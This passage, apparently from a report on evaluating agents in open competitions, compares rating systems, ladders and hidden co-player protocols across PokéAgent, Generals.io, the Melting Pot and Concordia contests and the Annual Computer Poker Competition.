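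Eight teams qualified under each set of rules, the top two by Elo and the next six by Bradley–Terry rating. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same kind of prediction as Elo, but it fits all the ratings at once to the agents' whole records, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. Teams needed at least 250 battles to be rated this way. Karten and colleagues call the mixture a compromise because Bradley–Terry is more accurate, but Elo lets a team recover from a poor start and did not require that many battles, which could be expensive for some methods.

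The choice of rating system can change who qualifies. The organisers compared four systems on more than 1.6 million matches. All four placed the same three agents at the top, but their rankings differed systematically from fourth place down, and the top eight agents reached the final. However, the organisers found that the measures agreed closely in the qualifying stage itself, so the choice may not have affected who qualified in 2025.

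Each match in the final went to the first side to win 50 battles. A side with a 60% chance of winning each battle would win such a match about 98% of the time, compared with 64.8% under Pommerman's first-to-two rule. With a 55% chance, it would win about 84% of the time. PA-Agent won the Gen 1 final 50–28 and FoulPlay won the Gen 9 final 50–14. Both knockout winners had also finished first among the entrants on the qualifying ladder.

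That agreement is good evidence of repeatability and weaker evidence of validity, because the finalists had been meeting on the ladder for weeks. Teams also ran their agents on their own computers and connected them to the server, so the organisers did not hold frozen copies in the way that Neural MMO's did. (MindGames, another NeurIPS 2025 contest, also followed an open ladder with a separate final.)

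#### The organisers' agents

The organisers put many agents of their own on the ladder. These kept it busy when few entrants were online and gave everyone some opponents in common. PokéAgent Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three kinds:

- simple scripted players, which filled the bottom of the ladder;
- PokéChamp agents, in which a language model picks moves, in some versions with the help of a search through possible continuations;
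- Metamon agents, which learned from recorded human battles and from self-play.

One Metamon policy played under two names, one using a small set of human-designed teams and the other using about 20,000 teams. Changing the teams varied the opposition without the need to train a new policy.

Some of these agents were public, so entrants could run them at home. The organisers kept several of the strongest private until the end, so that teams could play against them on the ladder but not train on them. The leaderboard split into groups. Many entrants finished just above the best public agent, while those who could compete with the private ones finished well ahead and qualified. Entrants evidently found it much easier to beat the agents they could practise against at home, but the private agents were also stronger, which would by itself produce part of the split.

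#### How each kind of method fared

Teams that built on the public Metamon policies took 13 of the 16 places in the finals. Porygon2AI, which used its own reinforcement-learning method, took one, and FoulPlay, a search program, took the other two. No team that relied on a language model to choose its moves qualified.

FoulPlay samples likely versions of the opponent's hidden team from statistics about human players, then searches ten or more turns ahead along promising lines. It came first in Gen 9 but only eighth in Gen 1, where PA-Agent led with a policy trained on human battles and then on six rounds of battles between models. So search did not dominate the learned policies here, although it had in Pommerman.

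The language-model agents' failure is harder to interpret, because they often ran short of time and either switched to a cruder method or lost on the clock. Karten and colleagues also describe "panic behavior", in which weaker models compounded one small mistake until they lost games they could still have won. The organisers have since opened a separate ladder with almost unlimited time, which should distinguish bad decisions from slow ones. One PokéChamp agent, using GPT-4o with search, had reached between 1300 and 1500 on the human ladder, so language models could play reasonably well when they had time. These results are for models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

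Results against people offer a partial check on the contest ladder. Showdown reports GXE, a player's estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent on its own ladder. In Gen 9, FoulPlay's author reports a GXE above 80% against people, while the organisers' best private agent had 64% and the best public agent had 50%. The three finished in the same order on the contest ladder. Three agents would match in order by chance one time in six, but the agreement is encouraging because the human opponents did not closely resemble any of the other entrants.

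### Generals.io: one fixed policy against people

Generals.io is an online strategy game whose public ladder mixes people and bots. Two players start on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, build armies and try to capture each other's base, or "general". Each player sees only the squares near their territory and a scoreboard showing both players' total land and troops. Each turn lasts half a second.

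In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for seven days on four GPUs. The policy played only against its current self and was rewarded only according to whether it won or lost. Training used no human games and no league. They then froze the policy and entered it on the ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026.

This case also tests robustness to unseen opponents, although it was not a competition like the others because the opponents had not entered anything. The policy never changed, so all the results belong to one agent. On Kaggle or PokéAgent, an entrant's rank could rise because they uploaded a better agent.

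#### The results

The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and met 173 accounts. Against people it did as follows:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |

None of the 24 opponents who played the agent at least ten times won more games than they lost. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the overall win rate, because a policy with a serious weakness against a common style would probably have lost more games than it won against at least one of them. Straka and colleagues estimate that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to win half their games against the agent, and the highest-rated human it played was rated 109.

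The games were unevenly spread across opponents. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played 249 and the next most frequent opponent played 130, so two people account for a third of the games. The 24 regulars account for 70%. The remaining 346 games involved roughly 145 accounts, each of which played the agent only two or three times.

The evidence that the agent beats the two best players is also uneven. Including games after the two-month window, it beat Mithraaaa 189–67, which luck cannot explain. It beat shimatetsu 32–18, and an equally strong player would do at least that well about 3% of the time. But the agent won seven of those games in September, after the window, and lost one. Within the window the score was 25–17, which an equal player would match or better about 14% of the time. The claim that the agent beats every top human therefore rests mainly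 on the long series against Mithraaaa and on the 70% win rate against highly rated players as a group.

#### What people add, and what they cost

The training used no human games, so every person's style was new to the policy. People also differ from one another in ways that programs trained with similar methods may not. They try to deceive, and after a loss they can plan for a rematch. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of another Pokémon format, accepts the human ladder as a useful measure of performance outside the training conditions for similar reasons, but notes that researchers cannot control which teams opponents bring.

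The Generals.io opponents may not have been entirely unseen in this report's sense. The final policy never trained on them, but Straka and colleagues had run earlier development versions from one of the accounts before the window, so they had some experience of how their agents did against these players.

Results against humans are also hard to repeat, because the players behind the 173 accounts will never return with the same skills, moods and opening habits. Some of the agent's advantage may come from speed. The agent took a median of 32 milliseconds per turn on a laptop, while a person has half a second to look at the board, decide and enter a move. Playing the same people at a slower pace would show how much of the agent's lead depends on speed.

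Straka and colleagues did not train an opponent specifically to beat the frozen policy. The adversaries that beat KataGo played a vast number of training games against it, so they searched for weaknesses much more thoroughly than people who play the frozen policy a few dozen times.

#### Playing from two accounts

The researchers ran the same policy on two accounts to collect games twice as fast, and got 596 games from one and 551 from the other. The accounts played each other 31 times, and the researchers left those games out because the policy was playing itself.

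The two accounts also affect the official standings. One of them was first in each of the ten weekly tables, the newer account in six weeks and the older in four. Counting whichever account was ahead slightly overstates the agent's strength, because the higher of two equally noisy ratings is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the true value. However, splitting the games between two accounts also makes each account's rating more uncertain. This lowers the displayed ratings, because the site, like Microsoft's TrueSkill leaderboards, shows a cautious rating that falls as uncertainty rises. Some rivals also had several accounts, including Mithraaaa, who had three.

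To deal with this, Straka and colleagues merged the accounts they could confirm and recomputed everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games in the window. The agent came first under every setting, but the certainty of its lead varied a good deal:

| Elo step size $K$ | Agent's lead | Chance that another player is at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 points | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 points | 6% |
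| 40 | 156 points | 25% |

A large $K$ gives more weight to the most recent games. With $K = 40$, a rating reflects only about the last ten games, and among thousands of players, someone is likely to have had a run of good results. A small $K$ makes more sense for a policy that never changes, although the people it is compared with do change.

How the rating system treats absent players matters even more. Under OpenSkill, a relative of TrueSkill, the chance that the agent was better than all 571 players with at least 100 games was between 97.7% and 99.3%. Assuming that a player's rating becomes less certain during a break lowered that chance to between 65% and 72%. The paper reports both results, and the site's own rule for absent players is not public. The direct results against strong players don't depend on these settings, so they deserve more weight than the exact size of the lead.

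### What pairing by rating costs

#### Ratings drift when the pool changes

In plain Elo, every point that one player gains comes from another. If a weak newcomer starts at 1000, loses 200 points and leaves, those points stay with the remaining players and raise their average rating slightly. If a newcomer starts at 1000, improves and leaves at 1300, the others have lost 300 points between them. A rating of 1200 may therefore indicate a different level of skill in October than in July, and an unchanged agent's rating may shift.

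Resets hide the problem without solving it. The PokéAgent ladder restarted for qualifying, and Generals.io began a new season partway through the agent's two months there. Frozen agents that stay on a ladder throughout are more helpful. If several of them lose 80 points over the same month, either the scale has moved or the competition has become stronger, and comparing results against only those agents can distinguish the two. PokéAgent's organisers had such agents on their ladder and have kept it open since the contest, with all of them active.

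#### Near-copies of public code

When entrants build on shared starter code, many agents in the pool are similar. On the football ladder, anyone could submit a strong public bot with a few changes. In PokéAgent, most finalists had started from the same family of policies. An agent that beats such a family gains rating from each member it meets. Balduzzi and colleagues described the same effect for exact copies of an opponent.

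The danger is greater on a ladder than in a round-robin tournament, because near-copies end up with similar ratings and the platform keeps pairing them with entries rated close to them. An entrant whose agent is rated among the copies will be tempted to train it specifically against the public version. This helps the agent rise above the copies in the ratings, and then it meets different opponents, as flyyufelix's did.

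An organiser could group entries that play alike and give each group the same total weight in the final ranking. This requires a measure of similarity, such as how often two agents choose the same action in the same position, and a somewhat arbitrary threshold for grouping them.

#### Opponents adapt to a visible leader

Competitors study the agents at the top of a public ladder. Football entrants downloaded the leaders' matches to imitate their play, and strong Generals.io players played the first-place agent dozens of times. A leader's rating therefore partly measures how well the agent holds up against opponents who have studied it, which a single tournament between entrants who haven't seen each other play does not measure.

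As in Neural MMO, entrants can avoid this by holding back their best version until the deadline. Kaggle's extra week of matches did not remove that advantage, because rivals could no longer change their agents in response. The early leader is more interesting for research. Straka and colleagues have published replays of every rated game, so others could check whether the agent's regular opponents won more often towards the end of the two months. If they did not, that would be good evidence that its style is hard to exploit by practice alone.

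#### Distant entries rarely meet

A ladder with many entries almost never pairs the top with the bottom. Even among PokéAgent's leading entrants, some pairs of teams had not played each other enough to give a win rate. The rating system fills these gaps on the assumption that there are no cycles of strength, such as A usually beating B, B usually beating C and C usually beating A.

That is usually right, except in the cases that a test of robustness most needs to find. On a large ladder, the adversaries trained to beat KataGo would lose to amateurs, and their ratings would fall towards amateur level within days. A platform that paired entries by rating would then almost never match them with KataGo, so KataGo would stay first and its weakness would go undiscovered.

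Smaller ladders are less exposed to this, because the leader often has no similarly rated opponent to play. On Generals.io, about a third of the agent's games against people were against players rated below 80, far below its own level, and it won 88% of them. A large ladder could get some of the same benefit by choosing opponents at random from the whole pool for one match in ten. Most of those matches would be one-sided and add little information to the ratings, but each upset would identify a pairing worth repeating.

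## The Melting Pot Contest of 2023: hidden groups of co-players

The Melting Pot Contest at NeurIPS 2023 tested entries alongside co-players that the organisers had built and kept hidden, whereas entrants on a public ladder can study their rivals for weeks. Players could often do well by cooperating, so the contest tested how policies cope with unfamiliar partners as well as unfamiliar rivals.

### The protocol

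The contest took its method from Melting Pot, the evaluation suite that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021. Every test in the suite has three ingredients:

- The *substrate* is the game itself, including the map, the objects and the rules. Entrants can train in it as much as they like.
- The *focal population* is the entry, which consists of one or more policies.
- The *background population* is a set of policies that the organisers train and withhold.

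A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population. Leibo and colleagues explain the idea with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in both situations. Scenarios therefore come in two modes. In resident mode, the focal players outnumber the background players, which tests whether a group can work with a few unfamiliar players. In visitor mode, the focal players are the minority and may have to adopt the majority's habits.

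The score is the focal players' average return, where a player's return is its total reward in an episode. If $N$ players take part and $m$ of them are focal, let $c_i$ be 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and let $R_i$ be player $i$'s expected return. Then

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i.$$

The entry does not learn during the test, though a policy with memory can still react to earlier events in the episode. The evaluator draws each focal player independently from the entry. In an entry with one policy that always works and another that always eats, the focal players would sometimes all be eaters, so the protocol favours generalists.

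*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The original study had the surprising result that policies trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust to unfamiliar co-players than policies trained to maximise their own reward.

### One scenario, player by player

In the game Clean Up, seven players share an orchard and a river. Players earn rewards only by eating apples, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Anyone can clean it, and everyone benefits, so each player would rather somebody else did the work.

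In one of the contest's public scenarios, the entrant's code controls six of the seven players in this game. Each of the six runs as a separate copy, sees only a small window of the map and cannot send messages to the other copies. The seventh player is a visiting "reciprocator", a bot supplied by the organisers that cleans when others clean. The apples it collects do not count towards the score.

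Suppose that two focal players do most of the cleaning and eat 10 apples each, the other four eat 40 each, and the reciprocator eats 30. (These numbers are invented.) The score is

$$\frac{2 \times 10 + 4 \times 40}{6} = 30,$$

and the seven players eat 210 apples in total. Now suppose that the focal players trick the reciprocator into doing most of the cleaning. They eat 33 apples each and the reciprocator eats 2. The score rises to 33, although the total falls to 200. An entry can therefore gain by exploiting a stranger, even in a game that the organisers chose as a test of cooperation.

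### Neither PvE nor PvP

As in PvE, the organisers supply fixed co-players. Neural MMO's entrants could test against its built-in teams every day, but most of Melting Pot's final scenarios stayed hidden until entrants could no longer change their policies. Melting Pot's background players are therefore much closer to unseen opponents.

Unlike in PvP, entries never play each other. An entry's score depends on how much reward its players collect, not on whether they collect more than the others. The visiting reciprocator is a potential partner, a potential victim and a competitor for apples at the same time.

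### The contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' own report, count more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Each team had to submit a focal population for all four games:

| Game | Players | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples and keep the river clean |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Gather "cooperate" or "defect" items, which decide the payoffs when two players meet |
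| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls, break into other rooms and defend their own |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates |

The organisers used reinforcement learning to train most of the background bots' behaviour. They first rewarded a bot for particular events, such as cleaning the river, and then used short scripts to choose which learned behaviour it followed at each moment. Some of the resulting bots always cooperate, some take turns, some free-ride, and "grim" ones cooperate until somebody defects on them and then defect permanently. The organisers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

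The contest had three phases, and its platform, AIcrowd, ran more episodes per scenario in each:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden, including those 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Entrants could use the public scenarios however they liked, including for training. For ten days in the practice phase, they saw their scores on the 12 hidden scenarios and could adjust their policies in response. For the final, each team chose up to three of its existing submissions, and its best score counted.

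The practice phase makes the final a slightly weaker test, because entrants had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final's scenarios. That feedback was only a score, without the bots' code or a description of their behaviour, so it was much less useful than a replay. The organisers could easily check the effect of this feedback by ranking the teams again on the other 39 scenarios.

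#### What a score of 1 means

Rewards differ greatly between games, so the organisers rescaled them. If $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the baselines, an entry with return $R$ receives

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

A score of 0 matches the worst baseline and 1 matches the best, but scores have no upper limit. The baselines came from *Melting Pot 2.0* and included three standard learning methods. Trivedi and colleagues also mention a random policy and "exploiters" trained on the test scenarios as ways to find the two ends of the scale.

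Because the organisers averaged scores over games, an entry that scored 2.4, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 would average 1.3 and finish ahead of one that scored 1.2 in every game, despite falling well short of the best baseline in two games. Something like this seems to have happened in the contest, as the top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. The organisers now think that ranking teams within each game would have been better.

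#### Did the entries generalise?

Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best baseline on the hidden scenarios. The same number beat it in the earlier phases, so changing the co-players did not cause a general collapse in performance.

The hidden scenarios were not very different from the public ones, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. The organisers generated both from the same broad types and varied details such as the number of focal players or the mixture of bots. In hindsight they suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended. For example, an entrant who had prepared for scenarios with one and two reciprocators was already fairly well prepared for a scenario with three.

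Trivedi and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped. The order also stayed the same when they averaged only the middle half of the runs by score, though the gaps narrowed. The ranking therefore looks repeatable on these 51 scenarios, but neither check tests whether it would hold if another organiser had chosen the unfamiliar co-players.

### A secret handshake wins

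The winning entry used hand-written policies, one for each game, instead of learned ones. Its developers watched the policies play and corrected their mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues attribute its success partly to the games' fairly intuitive rules, and expect learned policies to have an advantage in games that are harder to understand. Other entries that beat the baselines combined reinforcement learning with imitation, a shared team reward, or extra rewards for useful behaviour.

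The winning entry gave copies of the same policy a way to recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, each copy begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a set pattern. A neighbour that does not do the same must be a background player. The copies then avoid attacking one another, invade the background players' rooms and try to shoot those players from a safe position.

In Clean Up, the copies walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others only eat apples from then on. Copies of one policy can thus divide the work by where they are standing, even though drawing the players independently was supposed to discourage a fixed division of labour.

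One cleaner stops cleaning and goes to eat if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other does so if it has seen at least three. The single reciprocator described above could join both cleaners in the river. The first cleaner would then see two others and leave, and the reciprocator would have taken over part of the focal players' work. Trivedi and colleagues describe an even more selfish version of this tactic, in which the focal players start cleaning to get the background players to join in and then switch to eating apples.

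Several other leading teams had similar ideas. The team "monkey_king" also lined up its copies in Clean Up and gave them jobs according to how many teammates had arrived. "rookie" had its players mark the middle of their walls in Territory: Rooms as a signal. It also planned to identify teammates in Allelopathic Harvest by turning them blue, an unpopular color, but mixed up the codes for red and blue and did not notice until the last day. "MeltingTeam" thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with copies and defect against everyone else, but it found the two too hard to distinguish using images, so it trained its players simply to cooperate.

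These tactics worked on bots the entrants had never seen, so they are robust in a narrow sense. But they depend on the background players not copying the signal. Anyone who had watched a few games could build a bot that copied the opening moves and passed as a teammate. In a contest where entrants' bots played each other and replays were available, a rival would probably have tried this within weeks.

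#### Good for the entry, bad for the strangers

The background players' own returns are the most direct evidence of whether the high scorers cooperated. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with poor returns, and that this problem was worst among hand-written entries. In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two focal players killed the only background player and then shared the land peacefully.

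The organisers had expected learned policies, which would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and did not plan for hand-written ones that would. Leibo and colleagues had partly anticipated the risk two years earlier, when they suggested measuring the background players' return as a secondary score because harm to bots might indicate harm to people. *Melting Pot 2.0* repeats the suggestion and explains that the main score ignores the background players because the sum of everybody's reward would be useless in a purely competitive game, where it is always zero. But all four contest games mix common and conflicting interests, so the organisers could have included the sum.

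### Ability profiles from the scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to go beyond a single ranking and identify which cooperative abilities the contest scores revealed. Several of them helped organise the contest, so their reanalysis is not independent.

Tešić and colleagues analysed 26 submissions from twelve teams. The organisers had already tagged each hidden scenario with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Several tags always appeared together, so the researchers removed the duplicates. They also dropped every demand that was not associated with lower scores, because they reasoned that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor and treating newcomers well.

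The model, called a measurement layout, then works as follows:

1. Each entry has an unknown ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each demand $j$. It also has a "base chance" $\rho$, which stands in for the ability when a demand is absent.
2. For scenario $i$, let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if demand $j$ is present and 0 if it is not. The entry's chance of coping with that part of the scenario is
$$\lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j.$$
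3. The model multiplies the seven chances to predict the score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.
4. Bayes' rule then finds the abilities that best explain the entry's actual scores, along with the uncertainty about each.

For example, the best submission from team 1, the winner, has an estimated base chance of 0.837 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.416, while an entry from team 8 has 0.791 and 0.664. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts $0.837^7 \approx 0.29$ for team 1, well ahead of $0.791^7 \approx 0.19$ for team 8. If reciprocity is the only demand, team 1 falls slightly behind, with $0.837^6 \times 0.416 \approx 0.14$ compared with $0.791^6 \times 0.664 \approx 0.16$ for team 8.

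The paper's main finding is that high scorers tended to have a high base chance, while some lower scorers had more of the cooperative abilities, especially reciprocity and convention following. A high base chance means that a team did best where the scenarios made none of the seven demands. Tešić and colleagues conclude that some leading teams, including ones that used learning, may have gained their advantage in situations where cooperation mattered little.

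#### How accurate is the model?

For most entries, the model predicted scores better than guessing the entry's average. Two more flexible prediction methods were slightly more accurate but cannot give an ability profile. Tešić and colleagues interpreted an entry's profile only if the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores, a low threshold that several entries did not meet.

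An earlier version of the analysis, in the organisers' report, covered eight entries and used the identity of the game as well as the tags. Averaged over the eight entries, the mean squared error was 0.055 for guessing the average, 0.026 for the measurement layout and 0.013 for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. (These averages are recalculated from the individual results because the printed averages don't match them.) Knowing the tags and the game therefore cut the error by more than half.

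Neither analysis shows that the profiles predict behaviour with new co-players. Tešić and colleagues divided each scenario's 80 episodes into blocks of five and used a fifth of all the blocks as test data. If they chose the blocks at random, as is usual, nearly every scenario contributed to both the training and the test data, so the model had to predict more episodes with the same bots. Holding back whole scenarios would be a much harder test and closer to what a developer wants to know.

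#### Are these really cooperative abilities?

The model uses only the focal players' scores, so it cannot distinguish cooperation from successful exploitation. Team 1's best entry has a visitor ability of 0.97, far above most of its rivals. This might mean that it works well with unfamiliar players, or that it is good at taking their territory. Given the winner's hand-written tactics, the second explanation is at least as likely.

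The link between high scores and a high base chance is also partly to be expected. Many of the demands appear in only a few scenarios, so the base chance reflects a large part of an entry's results and would tend to rise with its overall score. The low background returns are better evidence that leading entries were uncooperative. The profiles indicate where the scores came from, and that an entry can top the table without being good at the things the contest was meant to test.

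### Who chooses the strangers?

The main objection to this format is that the organisers control which unseen co-players a policy meets. They chose the bots' characters, built them all in much the same way and decided how often each kind would appear. A policy could do well with all 51 groups and still fail with a partner whose behaviour no organiser had imagined. Other people's entries are more likely to behave in such unexpected ways, as Arnold did by crouching in the Doom contest.

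Defenders of the format can reply that hidden, fixed groups make scores repeatable. Every leading entry played 80 episodes in each of the same 51 scenarios, or 4,080 in all, so no entry benefited from a lucky draw of opponents. Unlike in Neural MMO's PvP track, the result also did not depend on who else entered, so an unchanged entry would get nearly the same score if the organisers ran it again. Because the groups are hidden, entrants cannot tune their policies to those groups, as they can to the opponents in ordinary PvE.

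Testing entrants against hidden groups of co-players works well for repeatability, but it leaves open whether the test is valid. The advantage also lasts only while the scenarios stay secret, and Trivedi and colleagues planned to publish all of them after the contest. Future entrants can then train on them, so the next contest needs new co-players. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is practical, since training a new group of co-players takes much less human work than designing a new game.

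The objection is stronger when all the bots come from one team. Organisers could ask several independent groups to contribute hidden bots, or add frozen entries from earlier contests. They could also have the leading entries play one another at the end, as the next contest did.

### The Concordia Contest: the same idea in words

Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024 for agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five games played entirely in text. In one, merchants haggle over prices. In another, workers decide whether to strike, which benefits them only if enough join in. A program called the Game Master reads what each agent tries to do, determines what happens and reports it to the players.

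Entrants wrote the code around a language model rather than training one. This code could store memories, do calculations and determine what the model was asked. Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one.

The organisers again used public scenarios for development, hidden ones for evaluation, and both resident and visitor modes. The hidden scenarios changed the setting and the number of players, and some included background players that tended not to cooperate. The best five or six agents (the report gives both numbers) then played scenarios with one another. This added some of the variety of PvP, but only among agents that had already done well with the organisers' bots.

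In Concordia, the 25 submitted agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. On Melting Pot's scale, 1 means matching the best baseline, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. A score of 1 in Concordia may also be impossible when the co-players are stubborn. Comparison with a baseline is easier to interpret. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' "rational agent", and most did about as well or worse.

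Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was also the ability that best separated the top agents from the baseline.

Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting to the public scenarios, rather than a limit on what language models can do, may explain the low scores. The choice of model also mattered, since Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the game. It was small even by the standards of 2024, and a stronger model might have scored much higher with the same code.

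The order at the top was more secure. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents with Elo and with several methods from voting theory, and the same three agents came out on top each time. These rankings still depended on the organisers' choices, because they all used results from the same 14 hidden scenarios.

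## The Annual Computer Poker Competition: two scoring rules and a test of the winners' weaknesses

The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two scoring rules, which in some years produced different winners from the same matches. In the Concordia Contest, by contrast, several ranking methods put the same three agents at the top. Researchers also tested some of the leading poker programs against an opponent that searches for their weaknesses, which gives evidence of their worst-case performance that is rare for an open competition.

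### Programs at the poker table

The competition began in 2006 and anyone could enter. Rubin and Watson (2011) say in *Computer poker* that entries typically represented the state of the art. Hobbyists competed with university groups and sometimes beat them. In 2012 Eric Jackson's Slumbot won both two-player limit events after four months of computation on low-end machines. The University of Alberta team it beat had supercomputers, according to *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a member of that team.

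The game is Texas Hold'em, mostly with two players. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Before the deal, one player must bet a "big blind" and the other a "small blind" of half that size. Limit poker fixes the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

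Every program played every other program. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that each pair played 40,000 hands in the first bankroll tournament. In 2008, nine limit programs played 60,000 hands per pair, or 2.16 million in total.

Some opponents were familiar, because a commercial product called Poker Academy included Alberta's programs and let its owners connect their own bots. In the Computer Poker Research Group's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*, Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, recalls expecting this to be a "huge disadvantage", since rivals could practise day and night. Alberta's entry, Hyperborean, belonged to the same family as one of the programs on sale, but it still won both 2006 tournaments.

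### Dealing every hand twice

Luck has a large effect on a single hand of poker, so the organisers used duplicate matches. Two programs played a series of hands, then switched seats and played the same cards again. The organisers wiped both programs' memories in between so that neither could remember which cards were coming.

Suppose program A has two aces, program B has two kings, and A wins 20 chips. Most players would win with those cards, so the win is weak evidence that A plays well. In the replay, B has the aces, and A plays the kings more cautiously than B did and loses only 16 chips. Over the two hands, both programs had the same cards, so A's 4-chip lead comes from how they played.

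In a simple model, A's result in the first hand is $s + L + e_1$, where $s$ is A's advantage in skill, $L$ is the luck of the cards and $e_1$ is any other randomness, such as a program's decision to bluff. In the replay the result is $s - L + e_2$. The average is

$$\frac{(s + L + e_1) + (s - L + e_2)}{2} = s + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2},$$

so the luck of the cards cancels. If $L$ has a standard deviation of 10 chips and each $e$ one of 6, the variance of a two-hand average falls from 68 to 18. Ordinary matches would need almost four times as many hands for the same precision.

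In practice, the savings can be much smaller. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, combined duplicate deals with another technique for reducing luck, but this narrowed their confidence intervals by only about 20%, as much as playing about 56% more hands would. Two no-limit programs can bet very different amounts on the same cards, which presumably stops much of the luck from cancelling out.

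Extra matches also help only if the cards differ from match to match. In 2016 the organisers ran additional matches to separate the top four no-limit programs, but a mistake with random seeds gave them all the same sequence of cards. According to the organisers' correction, *ACPC 2016* (Waugh, 2016), this left an effective sample size of two, in a sense, between the top programs. When the organisers ran new matches, Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 rose from third to first under one of the two scoring rules.

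### Total bankroll and instant run-off

The first rule, total bankroll, adds up what each program won or lost against all its opponents. The second, instant run-off, removes the program with the worst total, recalculates the totals using only the existing matches between the remaining programs, and repeats this until one is left.

The two scoring rules can rank the same programs differently. In an invented example with three programs, Steady beats Hunter by 1 chip per 100 hands and Novice by 2, while Hunter beats Novice by 10.

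| Program | Total against everyone | Total after Novice leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter | +9 | −1 |
| Steady | +3 | +1 |
| Novice | −12 | – |

Hunter wins on total bankroll because it takes so much from Novice. Steady wins the run-off because it beats the only other strong program.

#### The split result of 2008

This happened in the two-player limit event of 2008. According to the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008), GS4-Beta from Carnegie Mellon won on total bankroll, averaging 0.201 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed bet size in the early rounds). Yet it lost to all four programs ranked just below it. It came first because it won about 0.7 small bets per hand from each of the two weakest entries. Without those two, its average would have been 0.033, and it would have placed fifth of seven.

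The other rule that year ranked the programs by their wins and losses against each other, using a run-off. Alberta's Hyperborean08-Equilibrium came first with eight wins out of eight, though it had come third on total bankroll. One of those wins was by 0.002 small bets per hand with a stated uncertainty of 0.014, so chance could easily have reversed the result.

The no-limit event used only the run-off, with totals in chips, and its results show each elimination. The figures are average winnings per hand, again in small bets:

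| Program | All four | Without Ballarat | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | 1.378 | −0.618 | – |
| BluffBot 3.0 | 1.023 | 0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean08 | 0.954 | 0.367 | 0.109 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | – | – |

The run-off reversed the order of the top three. Tartanian2-Beta had won 5.371 small bets per hand from Ballarat but lost to both of the other programs in the top three.

The two rules have produced different winners in other years too. In 2012, Alberta's no-limit entry never lost a one-on-one match and won the run-off, but a program called Little.Rock won more chips from the weak entries and finished ahead of it on total bankroll. In 2010, the rules produced different winners in both two-player games (Computer Poker Research Group, 2010). By then some teams were entering a separate program for each rule, so the 2010 difference is weaker evidence about the rules themselves.

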